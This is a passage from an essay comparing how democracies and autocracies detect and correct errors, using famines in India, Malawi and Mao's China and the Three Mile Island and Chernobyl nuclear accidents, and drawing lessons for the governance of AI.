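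Ten years earlier, under the dictator Hastings Banda, the maize crop had fallen by about 60% and no famine followed. Donors supplied 234,000 tons of cereal aid in 1992, compared with 48,000 in 2002. Malawians could vote out their ministers in 2004, but they had no vote over the donors, who largely determined whether food would arrive. Malawi's anti-corruption bureau investigated the grain sales, and prosecutions followed, but only after the grain was gone.

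In Niger the failure was closer to the top of government. President Mamadou Tandja won re-election in December 2004. When hunger spread the following year, he denied that there was a famine, telling BBC reporters that his people looked well fed. The next presidential election was more than four years away, so he had little immediate reason to fear the voters.

### Large famines and functioning democracies

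Sen's defenders can reply that too few people died in such cases for the famine to count as substantial, or that the country was not democratic enough. Either reply can be fair, because a few hundred deaths in Malawi would be a different kind of event from the millions in Bengal, and a government that runs the main radio stations can hide a lot from voters who do not read newspapers.

Sen's claim becomes true by definition if people choose between these replies after seeing how many died. If 500 people died in Malawi, they can say the famine was not substantial, and if 85,000 died, they can say that perhaps Malawi was not a functioning democracy. Myhrvold-Hanssen complains that Sen never formally defined famine, and argues that Bihar qualifies under the descriptions Sen did give.

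Fixing the thresholds first solves this problem. Suppose a substantial famine is one that kills at least 100,000 people, and a democracy is any country that scores above 6 on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 to 10. Plümper and Neumayer used this cut-off for democracy, and their data contain five famines of that size. Four happened in autocracies, subject to the doubt about Bangladesh, and one happened in a democracy, Sudan in 1988. On these definitions Sen's rule has an exception, though it may still describe a tendency.

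Sudan is an exception. It had an elected government and a free press between 1986 and 1989, but famine struck the south, which had too few seats in the national assembly and got little newspaper coverage. The government was also fighting a civil war against southern rebels. Plümper and Neumayer point out that a government in that position may lose nothing by letting people in the enemy's region starve, and may even gain from it.

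This suggests a narrower and more useful version of Sen's claim, that an elected government prevents famine among people whose votes and voices it needs. Researchers can test this version without arguing over what counts as a real democracy, because they can establish who had votes and press coverage before they measure deaths.

### Hunger that makes no news

Drèze and Sen themselves pointed out that India prevented famines while tolerating widespread chronic hunger. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), they calculated that because India's normal death rate was higher than China's, it had more extra deaths every eight years or so than China had in its great famine. Myhrvold-Hanssen reported in 2003 that 53% of Indian children under five were malnourished, more than half a century after independence.

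Both of Sen's mechanisms are weaker against chronic undernutrition. A child who is underweight this year was probably underweight last year, so newspapers have nothing new to report and mostly ignore the subject. No particular decision by a minister caused the problem. The remedies, such as schools, clinics and land reform, cost far more than famine relief and take many years to work, so a government that starts them may be out of office before anyone sees the benefit.

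In 1981 women in Kerala could expect to live to about 68, compared with 52 in India as a whole. Myhrvold-Hanssen attributes Kerala's better record to land reform and education rather than to any difference in political freedom. But education and political freedom are hard to separate, because educated people read newspapers and ask more of their governments. The left-wing coalition behind these policies still lost the 2001 state election badly, a reminder that voters do not reliably reward slow improvements.

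### The word "independent"

Without the word "independent", the famine in Bengal would be a plain counterexample to Sen's claim, and the Irish famine of the 1840s arguably one too. About a million people died in the Irish famine, when Ireland was part of the United Kingdom. The UK had an elected parliament and lively newspapers, although few men and no women could vote. A century later Britain was a full democracy, but the people who starved in Bengal had no vote in its elections.

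The exclusion is legitimate if the claim is that democracy protects people who can vote out the government responsible for them, and it fits the incentive mechanism well. But it means we can't infer from the finding that a democracy will protect anyone else. British newspapers reported the hunger in Ireland at length, but the hungry still posed little political threat to ministers in London.

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the system that UN agencies and aid organisations use to identify famines, has confirmed famine in parts of Sudan since 2024 and in and around Gaza City in August 2025. Sudan fits Sen's rule, since the army had taken power in a 2021 coup and was fighting a civil war against a rival force. In Gaza, an elected Israeli government with a critical press at home controlled how much food could enter during its war with Hamas. Israel rejected the finding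 of famine, and after a ceasefire the IPC reported in December that no part of Gaza was still in famine. The people of Gaza could not vote in Israeli elections and had not voted for their own Palestinian authorities since 2006. Although the world had been reading about their hunger for months, they had no way to punish those who controlled the food.

Most people who use American AI systems live outside the United States and have no vote there. If one of these systems harms people in Kenya or Brazil, Sen's mechanism gives Congress little reason to act, unless Americans suffer the same harm or take up the cause. Kenyan and Brazilian voters can pressure their own governments, which may be able to restrict the product but cannot easily make its developer change it.

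### From famine to AI

Sen wrote that famine is in many ways the easiest case for showing what democracy can do. His finding carries over to AI only where the harm is similarly visible, can be traced to a person or institution that voters or courts can hold accountable, and is cheap to stop.

Starvation is visible to anyone who walks through a village. Some AI harms are nearly as visible, such as when families show reporters conversations in which a chatbot encouraged users to injure themselves. Others are harder to see, like chronic hunger. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects 3% more loan applications from one district than from another, the people it turns away will not know that they are victims, and a journalist would need the bank's records to find out.

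Blame for harm caused by AI is often harder to assign than blame for famine was in India. Voters in Bihar knew which party had governed their state. When an AI system gives a patient the wrong dose, the developer can blame the hospital's settings, the hospital can blame the model, and both can point out that a regulator approved it. Malawi's voters had similar trouble assigning blame among ministers, grain traders and donors.

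A harm can continue for years, even when people can see it and know who is responsible, if stopping it is expensive. From 2015 the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used an automated calculation, much simpler than modern AI, to demand repayments from people on welfare, many of whom owed nothing. By early 2017 newspapers were reporting the errors, and everyone knew which government ran the scheme. But ministers were counting on it to save a great deal of money. They defended it, won the election of May 2019, and abandoned its central method only that November, when they were about to lose in court. A company that earns billions from an AI system, or an army that relies on one for defence, would have much more to lose by switching it off.

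Elected governments facing famine also had help that governments dealing with AI may lack. Bihar could draw on American grain, which fed its people with little sacrifice by other Indians, and officials had known since the nineteenth century what to do when a harvest failed. If an advanced AI system caused harm that its developers could not explain, a government might have a strong incentive to act and still not know how.

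## How autocracies lose information and what they use instead

The fourth premise of the error-correction argument is that autocracies correct their mistakes more slowly than democracies. Autocracies lack the elections and free press that Sen credited with preventing famine, but that alone doesn't establish the premise. An autocrat has his own reasons to want accurate news, since hungry peasants may revolt and he may be killed if he loses a war, and he can order his officials to supply it. People who doubt that this works usually cite Soviet secrecy over Chernobyl or the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan, but the deadliest example is the famine in China under Mao Zedong.

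### Why bad news stops on the way up

Suppose a county official discovers that the harvest has failed. His superior has promised a good one and may punish whoever brings the news. If he admits the shortfall while the next county claims a record, its official will get the promotion instead. So he inflates his figure, and the officials above him, who have the same worries, do the same. If each of four levels of government adds 10%, the ruler receives a figure 46% too high.

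This can happen in any large organisation. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) suggests that it may have happened at Lehman Brothers, whose chief executive fired two dissenting risk managers before the bank collapsed in 2008. But in a democracy reporters and opposition politicians can visit the county themselves and publish what they find.

A ruler might avoid the problem by appointing honest and capable advisers. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) offers a reason many rulers do not. In its model, a dictator faces a rival and does not know whether her own position is vulnerable. She can choose a safe policy, which requires a sacrifice, or a risky one, which requires none but brings her down if she is vulnerable. She appoints an adviser to find out whether she is. He may betray her by telling her that she is safe when he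 believes otherwise, hoping that the rival will reward him.

A competent adviser is more dangerous to a dictator than a mediocre one. When he concludes that she is vulnerable, he is probably right, so he can betray her with little fear of punishment. A mediocre adviser is less sure. Suppose the dictator is as likely to be vulnerable as not, loyalty earns the adviser 1, and a failed betrayal loses him 3. An adviser who is right 90% of the time will betray her if success earns him more than about 1.4, while one who is right 60% of the time will need more than about 3.7. Dictators with more to lose will give up more competence for loyalty.

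Repression raises those stakes. Killing a rival makes an immediate challenge less likely, but it gives a successful challenger a reason to kill the dictator, who would be dangerous to leave alive. With her life at risk, the dictator picks less competent advisers and makes worse decisions. She has little reason to stop killing because she cannot recover her reputation. In the model, a leader who has killed one defeated rival always kills the next.

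The model fits palace plots better than wars or harvests. Egorov and Sonin accept that treason did not cause Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait or Putin's of Ukraine, but argue that loyal, incompetent advisers also fail to warn of policy disasters. Their argument is plausible, but a list of disasters cannot show how often autocrats decide well. They mention Francisco Franco, who introduced competent economic reforms late in his rule, though only after greatly reducing repression. They also point out that a democracy invaded Iraq in 2003 after badly underestimating the costs.

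If they are right, an autocrat's early record is a poor guide to his later decisions. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*, Egorov describes Putin's first-term economic policies as relatively sound. A country might likewise manage AI competently for a decade and then lose the people who made that possible.

### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China rapidly and merge its farms into communes. Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, who ran economic planning, had wanted a slower pace, and Mao forced them to say publicly that they had been wrong. Cautious provincial leaders lost their posts and enthusiasts were promoted. Mao was choosing loyalty over competence, but he was near the height of his power, so he fits Egorov and Sonin's picture of a fearful, declining dictator less well.

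Officials were soon competing to report extraordinary crop yields. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tons per hectare. By September Qinghai had claimed 64 tons, and Guangdong 450 tons of rice per hectare, dozens of times what good modern farms produce. In the data that Fan and colleagues use, all 22 provinces exaggerated their 1958 output, by amounts ranging from 13% in Jilin to 308% in Shandong.

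The leaders knew the reports were inflated and tried to allow for it. That November the vice-premier in charge of agriculture discounted them and guaranteed Mao at least 375 million tons of grain, but the true harvest was about 200 million. Somewhat better figures may have existed, since the head of the statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but keep the genuine numbers in case Beijing later asked for them.

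Mao worried about what to do with the imaginary surplus. At his suggestion, farmers planted grain on about a tenth less land in 1959, and the government raised net grain exports to a record 4.2 million tons. The harvest fell by 15%, but the state took more grain from the countryside than the year before. Village grain stores ran out over the winter, and the worst starvation followed in early 1960.

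The party leadership had a chance to prevent this when it met at Lushan in July 1959. Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, wrote to Mao criticising the Leap and the false harvest reports. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) describes him as the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine, though Fan and colleagues say his letter did not mention one. Mao purged Peng, and local officials went on reporting high yields out of fear. The state collected its grain in October and November, so the leaders would have had about three months to lower the quotas if they had listened to him.

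Mao learned of the mass deaths in Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan, only in October 1960, a year after they began. He then sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening. Once he accepted that there was a famine, the government acted on a scale that few democracies could match. It sent millions of workers back to the land, reduced procurement, and raised grain imports from about 66,000 tons in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961. Fan and colleagues estimate that annual deaths fell from about 10 million to 2 million. The correction came nearly three years after the first inflated reports.

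Estimates of the death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million. *The Ripple that Drowns?* (Ó Gráda, 2007) treats 25 million as no less plausible than 15 million, and notes that even the lower figure would make this the deadliest famine on record.

### How far false information explains the deaths

Meng and colleagues think slow information and rigid quotas caused many of the deaths in China's Great Famine. They calculate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the 804 they think people needed to stay alive. So some places must have had far less than the average. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the regions that grew more food.

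Quotas based on old harvests can produce this pattern even if everyone is honest. Suppose each person in two regions needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. One region normally grows 400 kilograms per person and the other 250, and the state takes everything above 200. If both harvests fall by 15%, to 340 and about 212, but the state still takes 200 and 50, the more fertile region is left with 140 kilograms per person and the other with about 162. Meng and colleagues attribute 32–43% of the famine deaths to this mechanism. They blame the slow harvest counts on poor communications, understaffing, and purges that had removed many statisticians.

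Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas had not been so rigid before. When floods struck Hubei in 1954, the state cut its procurement there from 1.95 million tons to 1.5 million and sent grain in. They think Beijing stopped making such adjustments in 1959 because it no longer knew which harvests had failed. As evidence, they compare grain transfers between provinces, which Beijing controlled, with the grain that provincial officials sold back to their own villages. Provincial officials were already selling back more in the worst-hit provinces in 1959, but Beijing's transfers did not favour those provinces until 1961.

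The same pattern would appear if Beijing had known about the famine but put cities and exports first. Fan and colleagues doubt this, because peasants were the party's main supporters and Mao eventually reversed course. That is a fair argument against the view that he knowingly accepted millions of deaths, but it does not rule out wilful blindness. In April 1959 Mao circulated a report that 25 million people in fifteen provinces were short of food. When some local officials reported shortages that year, Beijing told them to find their own solutions, and months later they announced that the problem was under control.

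James Kung and Shuo Chen put more weight on ambition, arguing in 2011 that provincial leaders who were only alternate members of the party's Central Committee seized more grain than full members because they had more to gain from promotion. According to Meng and colleagues, this effect would explain about 16% of the deaths. But in 2023 the editors of the *American Political Science Review* issued an expression of concern about the 2011 paper, *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, warning that errors may make its core findings unreliable and that the original data are unavailable. Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014) compared officials ranked close to the line between alternate and full members and found a gap three times the average one. This supports the original claim, though a check by someone other than Kung or Chen would be more convincing.

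None of these percentages measures deaths caused by false reports. An ambitious official may seize grain while knowing how little there is, and an honest count can arrive too late. Ó Gráda also stresses bad weather and extreme poverty, but still holds the regime responsible for many millions of deaths. The false reports clearly encouraged the exports and the reduced sowing. But at Lushan a warning reached Mao, and he punished the man who gave it. Better information alone would not have solved that problem, because Mao had staked his authority on the policy.

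### Death ceilings

In 2004 China's central government began setting each province annual "death ceilings" for several kinds of accident, including workplace accidents. Provincial leaders who exceeded them damaged their chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that reported deaths bunched at or just below the ceiling. Fisman told the American Economic Association that provincial leaders were making sure "to get 1,300 but not 1,301".

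Safety measures alone could hardly have produced this. Even if fatal accidents were independent of one another, a province that expected 1,300 deaths would typically miss that number by a few dozen through chance. The figures for the first three quarters also showed no bunching, which suggests that officials adjusted the totals near the end of the year.

Reported deaths fell by about 45% between 2005 and 2012. Some of this fall was probably real, and the bunching does not show how much was false. The central government could not easily tell either, so it might have kept an ineffective safety measure or scrapped one that worked. A ministry that gave AI companies a yearly limit on serious incidents could expect the same difficulty.

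Officials in democracies manipulate targets too. In 2013 a British police officer told a parliamentary committee that his force was misrecording crimes, and within months the UK Statistics Authority withdrew its official seal of approval from police crime figures. The officer could take his evidence to people who did not depend on his superiors for promotion.

### Petitions, internal reports and tolerated journalists

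Autocrats know that subordinates lie to them, so they have developed other sources of information. China's petition offices accept complaints about local officials, and reporters at the state news agency Xinhua write confidential reports for leaders on subjects they may not cover in public. Both sources can fail because officials still have reasons to hide bad news. Until 2013, Beijing ranked localities by the number of petitioners who reached the capital, which led some local governments to send men to intercept them.

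Local journalism can work better because local officials do not control all of it. *China's Strategic Censorship* (Lorentzen 2014) models a government that lets reporters expose local corruption but fears that readers will discover how widespread discontent is. The government does best by allowing less criticism as tensions rise. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin 2009) argues that dictators without oil need capable officials to produce growth, and so need a press that can expose bad ones. It also finds that media were less free in oil-rich autocracies. By the same reasoning, a ruler with income from highly automated industries might tolerate less journalism.

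In April 2003 the *Southern Metropolis Daily*, a newspaper in Guangzhou, reported that a young migrant named Sun Zhigang had died after a beating in police custody. Within two months the central government abolished the detention system under which he had been held. Few elected governments would have acted faster. The next year a court imprisoned two of the newspaper's managers for corruption, and many Chinese journalists took this to be revenge. A 2017 survey found about 175 investigative reporters in the country, roughly half as many as six years earlier.

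Partial press freedom is most useful to a ruler when somebody else is at fault. He can blame a county chief for a beating or a mine owner for an explosion, and gain credit for punishing them. But no Chinese newspaper could have reported in 1959 that Mao's own policy was starving people.

### China's AI rules and who may report a failure

China regulated chatbots quickly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI the following April. The final rules took effect on 15 August 2023. The EU's AI Act, a much broader law, took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. China added rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2025 and added an AI provision to its Cybersecurity Law in January 2026.

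The regulator also listened to criticism. Its draft would have made companies guarantee the accuracy of their training data and retrain a model within three months of finding forbidden output. After companies and academics objected, the regulator dropped the deadline, asked for "effective measures" to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that are not offered to the public. It corrected these errors without an election, though it helped that the government wanted many of the objectors to succeed.

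The Chinese authorities have dealt fairly quickly with at least one visible failure. In March 2025 three students died in a Xiaomi car whose driver-assistance system had been on until seconds before the crash. News spread on social media, and Xiaomi published a timeline of the car's last moments three days later. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to advertise such systems as "autonomous driving", and in September Xiaomi announced a software update for nearly 117,000 cars. But a fatal crash is hard to hide, and the fault lay with a company rather than the leadership.

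Detecting less visible failures depends on reporting. Under the 2023 rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities, and users may complain to regulators. Since November 2025, companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they run critical infrastructure, and members of the public can report incidents too. The deadlines are strict, but they apply only to informing the state, so officials can still delay public disclosure for as long as they like.

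The rules also treat some accurate answers as faults. Generative AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that threatens state power. A provider must therefore correct a chatbot that gives a truthful account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and can do so by making it refuse to discuss them.

In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, software used all over the world, and reported it to the foundation that maintains it, so the maintainers could start repairing it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

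A Chinese developer that noticed dangerous behaviour in a model would therefore have good reason to tell regulators but no one else. Researchers abroad can test the models whose weights Chinese companies publish, but they cannot see how state agencies use them. If regulators are competent and their superiors want to know about faults, reporting them privately could get them fixed quickly. Private reporting would be much less reliable if the fault lay in a programme that the country's leader had personally championed.

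### Machine learning as a source of information

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that people who expect AI to solve the autocrat's information problem overlook the risk that it may return his own errors to him with an appearance of scientific authority. Machine learning finds patterns in the data that a government collects, and those data reflect the government's existing beliefs and the fears of the people it watches. This risk exists even in China, which has more than a billion people and weak protections against state surveillance, and which the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee has compared to OPEC, with data as its oil.

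Suppose the police believe that one district is disloyal and post half their officers there, though only a tenth of the population lives in it. Even if critical remarks are equally common everywhere, about half of the remarks the police record will come from that district. A system trained on these records will rate its residents as nine times as suspect as everyone else and recommend sending more officers. Police in democracies can make the same mistake, but defence lawyers, reporters and the residents themselves have a better chance of exposing it.

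Later research gives the thesis some support. In a working paper called *The Digital Dictator's Dilemma*, the political scientist Eddie Yang trained AI systems to recognise posts that Chinese censors would remove. The systems were less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression, because people had stopped writing the posts the systems needed to learn from. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people spoke more openly. More data did not easily solve the problem, although data from the uncensored internet abroad helped.

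However, surveillance can reduce unrest without telling a ruler what people think. Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local governments bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. AI can therefore be useful to autocrats. This is still consistent with Farrell and colleagues' main claim, because a government that prevents protests also loses one of the few signals that a policy has gone badly wrong.

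AI is a more promising check on subordinates when it uses physical measurements, which are harder for frightened citizens and ambitious officials to distort. Luis Martínez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official growth figures with satellite images of lights at night and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%. A ruler can make the same comparison. With satellite images of the fields, Mao could have discovered in 1958 that Guangdong was not growing 450 tons of rice per hectare. But he would still have had to accept what the images implied about the Great Leap Forward, and he refused to accept that from Peng.

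## Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents resemble AI failures more closely than famines do, because only specialists can see most of the faults and the builders have reasons to keep quiet about them. On 28 March 1979 a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the accident released too little radiation to seriously threaten the health of people nearby. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. American reporters had the story of their accident within hours, while Soviet officials told the public nothing for almost three days. This is the usual contrast, and a fair one, but the comparison should start earlier, because before each accident engineers had noticed a fault that would play a large part in it, and nobody had corrected it.

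### Warnings before the accidents

At Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened when the pressure rose, as it should have, but then stuck open and let cooling water drain out of the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators believed it was shut, and a misleading water gauge made the system seem to be getting too full, so they cut the flow from the emergency pumps from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (the Kemeny Commission) concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps alone.

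Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, had made the same mistake after the same kind of valve stuck open. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and a backup valve stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so no serious harm followed. Both the manufacturer and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), investigated. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned his colleagues that at full power the core might well have been damaged. An NRC official pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error, and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, sent his own analysis to both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC. Neither alerted the companies that ran the plants. Babcock & Wilcox's relief valves had stuck open nine times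 before Three Mile Island, and the Kemeny Commission found that the company had not told its customers about these failures either.

The Soviet fault was in the emergency control rods of the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl. Each rod had a section that absorbed neutrons, to slow the chain reaction, and a length of graphite below it. When operators pulled a rod all the way out, 1.25 metres of water remained beneath the graphite. The rod took 18 seconds to go fully back in. As it entered, it first replaced this water with graphite, which absorbs fewer neutrons, and this could briefly raise the power at the bottom of the reactor. In some conditions, therefore, pressing the emergency shutdown button would speed up the reaction before slowing it.

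The fullest official account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, by safety advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It reprints the 1991 report of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg, who had worked at Chernobyl, which may have made him more sympathetic to its operators. His commission reported that engineers had discovered the rod effect in late 1983 while starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4, which later exploded.

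The effect looked small at the time. A letter about the Ignalina tests, translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, gives its maximum as about 3% of the amount that would make a reactor's power rise too fast to control. But the scientists responsible for the RBMK warned that further analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer informed the other RBMK plants, said he would change the design, and recommended that operators never fully withdraw more than 150 of the rods. He did not change the design, and the plants never adopted the limit. The Shteynberg commission judged that the limit would have been too weak anyway.

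An earlier accident, in November 1975, released radioactivity from the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad. Officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. A ministry commission privately recognised that the reactor's design was at fault and discussed a faster emergency shutdown system, but the people running other RBMK plants never learned the real causes. A new rule required them to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 control rods remained in the core. According to an account in Nuclear Engineering International, staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought the rule was meant to help them keep the power evenly distributed. They did not know that breaking it could make the emergency shutdown hazardous, and the Chernobyl operators broke it on the night of their accident. The rule was a partial correction, and officials weakened it by concealing the reason for it.

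The Soviet nuclear establishment did better than the American one in one respect, because the designer told other plants about the control rods, while nobody told American plant owners about the relief valve. Soviet engineers reported the rod effect frankly, so fear of bringing bad news, the usual explanation for an autocrat's ignorance, does not seem to have been the main problem. In both countries, the warnings reached people who could have acted on them but did not.

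American engineers whose superiors ignored them could also go to a newspaper or a congressional committee, which Soviet engineers could not do. None of the three who raised the alarm after Davis-Besse seems to have gone to either before Three Mile Island. A stuck valve that hurts no one also makes a poor news story, and much of what AI developers learn from testing is about problems that have hurt no one.

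### The first days

*Three Mile Island* (Walker 2004) reconstructs the American accident hour by hour. Walker was the NRC's historian, though he writes that the agency placed no restrictions on him. At about 4 a.m. a valve stuck open. At 6:22 a supervisor who had just arrived for the next shift worked out that it was probably open and had a backup valve closed. The staff declared an emergency at 6:56 and telephoned the state's emergency agency six minutes later, as their plan required.

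The public learned of the accident partly by luck. A traffic reporter for a Harrisburg pop station heard a police notice on his citizens band radio, and his news director called the plant. The switchboard mistakenly connected him to the control room, where someone told him they had a problem and couldn't talk. The station broadcast the story at 8:25, about four and a half hours after the accident began and an hour and a half after the staff declared an emergency.

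Much of what the public heard next was wrong. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, first announced that a malfunction would put the plant out of service for about a week. Later that morning Lieutenant Governor William Scranton told reporters that radiation levels had not risen. The state's only nuclear engineer then said that the company had found radioactive iodine across the river, which was also wrong. But Pennsylvania took its own measurements, and by the afternoon had found slightly raised radiation as far away as Harrisburg. Scranton angrily demanded that the company send someone to explain.

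The Kemeny Commission found no systematic cover-up, but concluded that the public had been poorly served. Metropolitan Edison played the accident down on the first day, and later that week the NRC exaggerated the danger because its experts made scientific errors about a hydrogen bubble in the reactor. On 30 March the governor advised pregnant women and preschool children within five miles to leave. About 144,000 people left, most of whom he had not advised to go. Open argument among officials gave outsiders a chance to catch mistakes, but it also frightened many people who were in little danger.

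The reactor at Chernobyl exploded at 1:23 a.m. on a Saturday, during a test of an emergency power supply. The nearly 50,000 residents of Pripyat, the town beside the plant, spent that day much as usual, many of them outdoors. The authorities evacuated them on Sunday afternoon without telling the rest of the country. On Monday morning radiation alarms went off at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes checked their own reactors, concluded from the wind that the fallout came from the Soviet Union, and asked Moscow about it. Soviet television broadcast a short statement at nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, did not speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

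The silence did most of its harm through milk, because cows that graze on contaminated grass pass radioactive iodine into their milk, and the iodine collects in children's thyroid glands. Half of it decays every eight days, so a warning is most useful in the first few weeks. Many rural families in contaminated areas kept drinking local milk during that time. By 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people who had been children or teenagers in the affected areas. Few of these patients died of the disease. The milk probably caused a large share of the cases, and prompt warnings and supplies of clean milk could have prevented many of them.

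Among other governments, democracies did not always respond to Chernobyl better than autocracies. Communist Poland began handing out protective iodine on 29 April and gave it to more than ten million children. In democratic France, the agriculture ministry falsely announced on 6 May that distance had completely spared the country from the fallout. French newspapers were attacking the claim within a week. Poland's rulers had less reason to hide the danger than Soviet officials did, because they were not responsible for the accident.

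### Inquiries and repairs

President Jimmy Carter appointed the Kemeny Commission two weeks after Three Mile Island, and it reported that October. It criticised the company, the manufacturer and the NRC, and pointed out that, based on the likelihood given in a 1974 government study, the United States should have expected such an accident by then. Critics could attack the commission just as openly. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, in *Assesment of J. Kemeny’s Report from Pres. Commission on Accident at TMI*, accused it of writing carefully to avoid clear answers.

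The commission also repeated an important mistake. It cited an NRC study which estimated that between zero and a few tons of fuel had become liquid. According to Walker, researchers later discovered that about half the core had melted, which would be roughly 50 tons. Nobody had hidden this. The commission warned that the damage would remain uncertain until somebody could examine the core, and a freer press could not have made that possible in 1979.

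The NRC acted before the inquiry finished. In early April it instructed the owners of similar reactors not to shut off the emergency pumps too soon. It later required better instruments, training and emergency plans, and issued no new operating licences until 1980. In December 1979 the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and circulate reports of incidents, so that another incident like the one at Davis-Besse would not go unnoticed. The institute keeps its assessments of individual plants confidential, partly so that staff will speak freely. The United States therefore relied on private criticism as well as public inquiry to correct errors after Three Mile Island, though the private inspectors worked alongside a public regulator that could shut a plant down.

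Soviet scientists presented their explanation to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences*, by the USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, attributed the disaster mainly to an "extremely improbable combination" of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisers found this plausible. The Soviet delegation did not mention the faulty control rods, although reports to the government's investigators had identified defects in the design by early June.

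Foreign scientists helped to uncover the omission. Some who tried to reproduce the explosion from the Soviet data could not match the published power surge, and suggested the control rods as an additional cause. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference in autumn 1987. A Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each that July.

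The Shteynberg commission later found that Soviet officials had wrongly accused the operators of breaking several rules. For example, no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor at such low power. The IAEA therefore shifted much of the blame to the reactor's design in 1992, but it still severely criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in its planned condition. It thought the control rods had probably been decisive.

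Soviet engineers had meanwhile been repairing the other reactors. Within six weeks of the explosion, the authorities had announced the main changes, including 30 extra neutron absorbers in each core, a minimum of 30 control rods instead of 15, and a new limit on withdrawal that kept nearly all the rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers later installed rods without the column of water at the bottom, cut the time for full insertion from 18 seconds to 12, and added a separate emergency system that worked in 2.5 seconds. As the Shteynberg commission observed, these measures made little sense if the operators alone had been at fault. The authorities disclosed the repairs but said little about the defects that had made them necessary.

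| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers notice the fault | September 1977 | November–December 1983 |
| The accident happens | 28 March 1979 | 26 April 1986 |
| The public learns of the accident | About 4½ hours later | About 68 hours later |
| Officials publicly acknowledge the fault | By October 1979 | Autumn 1987 |
| Similar reactors start to change | April 1979 | By early June 1986 |

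Correction time, measured from the first clear warning, was about a year and a half in the United States and two and a half years in the Soviet Union. In both countries, nearly all of that time had passed before the accident. The Americans started making changes about a week after their accident, and the Soviets about six weeks after theirs. The difference in disclosure was much greater. The Soviet Union in effect began reversing the mistake (the fourth step) more than a year before it finished making the mistake known (the second).

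This complicates the claim that autocracies are slow to correct what they conceal. Once a catastrophe had forced Soviet leaders to pay attention, they could repair the reactors without admitting why the repairs were needed. But secrecy meant that the court sentenced the three men while the public knew only part of the explanation, and that outsiders had little means of checking the repairs. For many of the repairs, the IAEA's advisers could write in 1992 only that they had "been told" of them. The Shteynberg commission added that the public remained very suspicious of official assurances that such an accident could not happen again.

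### Windscale and Kyshtym

Two accidents in the autumn of 1957 provide a test of whether democracies also disclose more than autocracies about their military programmes. On 10 October workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found that a reactor making plutonium for British bombs was on fire. The public heard about the fire the next day, and within a week the authorities had banned milk from an area of about 200 square miles. The public warning was prompt and useful compared with the one after Chernobyl.

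But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, refused to publish the inquiry report he received later that month. He was trying to persuade the United States to share its nuclear secrets, and he feared the report would help Americans who opposed sharing them. In November his government published a shorter account, which blamed the accident partly on poor instruments and partly on errors of judgement by staff. The full report came out only in January 1988. Britain still corrected some of what had gone wrong. It closed both Windscale reactors for good, and in 1959 Parliament created a licensing system for nuclear sites, though it exempted those of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran Windscale.

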